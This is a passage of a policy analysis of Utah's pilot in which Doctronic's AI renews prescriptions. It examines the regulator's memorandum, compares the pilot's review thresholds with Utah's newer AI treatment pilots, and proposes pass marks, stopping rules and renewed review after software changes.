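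The office admitted that this comparison has limits. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember her. Past records also matter most in chronic disease. Yet the office recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth visit, and note the reason if they decline both.

The memorandum is inconsistent about laboratory monitoring. It says that compulsory records would add little safety because the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine monitoring. Yet it proposes lab tests for two drugs on the list. Patients would need current results on file before renewing apixaban, and a blood test within 30 days of the first refill for chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure pill.

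It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and the state has removed it. Flecainide had been in the same class as dozens of common heart and blood-pressure drugs, so 250 clean prescriptions in that class might not have included any for flecainide.

### When to advance, stop and go back

The signed agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including the AI's approval rate and its agreement with physicians, but sets no pass mark for any of these measures. Utah has been stricter in two newer pilots, in which AI may start acne treatment or plan pelvic-floor exercises. The table uses the state's published description of those pilots.

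| | Doctronic, as signed | Newer treatment pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Review at the start | One physician | Two independent physicians for each prescription |
| Condition for less review | A number of cases | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops over hundreds of cases |
| Final audit | 5% to 10% a month | At least 10% a month |
| Trigger for full review | None specified | A severe adverse event or critical failure |

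A *hard stop* is a rule that always blocks a case or sends it to a person, for example if an acne patient is pregnant. Other things being equal, starting a treatment is riskier than continuing one, but it is still odd that an acne cream has firmer rules than a blood thinner. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state launched the newer pilots together with a plan for outside evaluators. According to the state's FAQ page, such evaluators will vet new proposals.

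A pass mark needs to define what counts as agreement. Under a 95% rule, Doctronic's first results would fail if only the first physician's opinion counted (91%) and pass if either physician's approval were enough (97%). The state should choose the measure before seeing the results, and base it on serious errors as well as agreement. Independent physicians with the patient's full record should judge at least a sample of cases. Each risk group also needs its own limit, so that thousands of error-free antihistamine renewals can't help blood thinners qualify for the next stage.

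The rule for stopping has to work while cases are still coming in. Suppose the state halts phase two for a group at the third serious error. If the true error rate is 1%, the halt will almost certainly happen within 1,000 patients, and after about 300 on average. If the rate is 0.1%, the chance of a halt within those 1,000 patients is only 8%. But a halt protects few people if the reviews come late. A physician who reviews a 30-day renewal the next day can still call the patient, but after a month the patient will have finished the pills.

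When a software change lets the AI approve new kinds of case, those cases should go back to phase one, whatever the old version achieved. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it now refers too cautiously. If tuning led the AI to approve all 87 unnecessary referrals in the earlier table, along with 19 of the 193 that physicians thought justified, it would approve 826 requests instead of 720, including 19 that physicians wanted to see. The state says it isn't rushing to reduce caution, but Michelle Mello of Stanford, whose commentary TechTarget describes, warns that vendors may make significant changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it first received.

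Utah can modify or cancel the Doctronic pilot at any time, but someone has to decide to do so, perhaps when thousands of patients already rely on the service. Agreeing in advance on what would trigger a return to full human review avoids having to argue about it then. The return also has to be feasible. If the AI handles 500 renewals a day and each review takes three minutes, full review would take 25 hours of physicians' time a day, and the company would need to keep those physicians available even after it stopped needing them for routine reviews.
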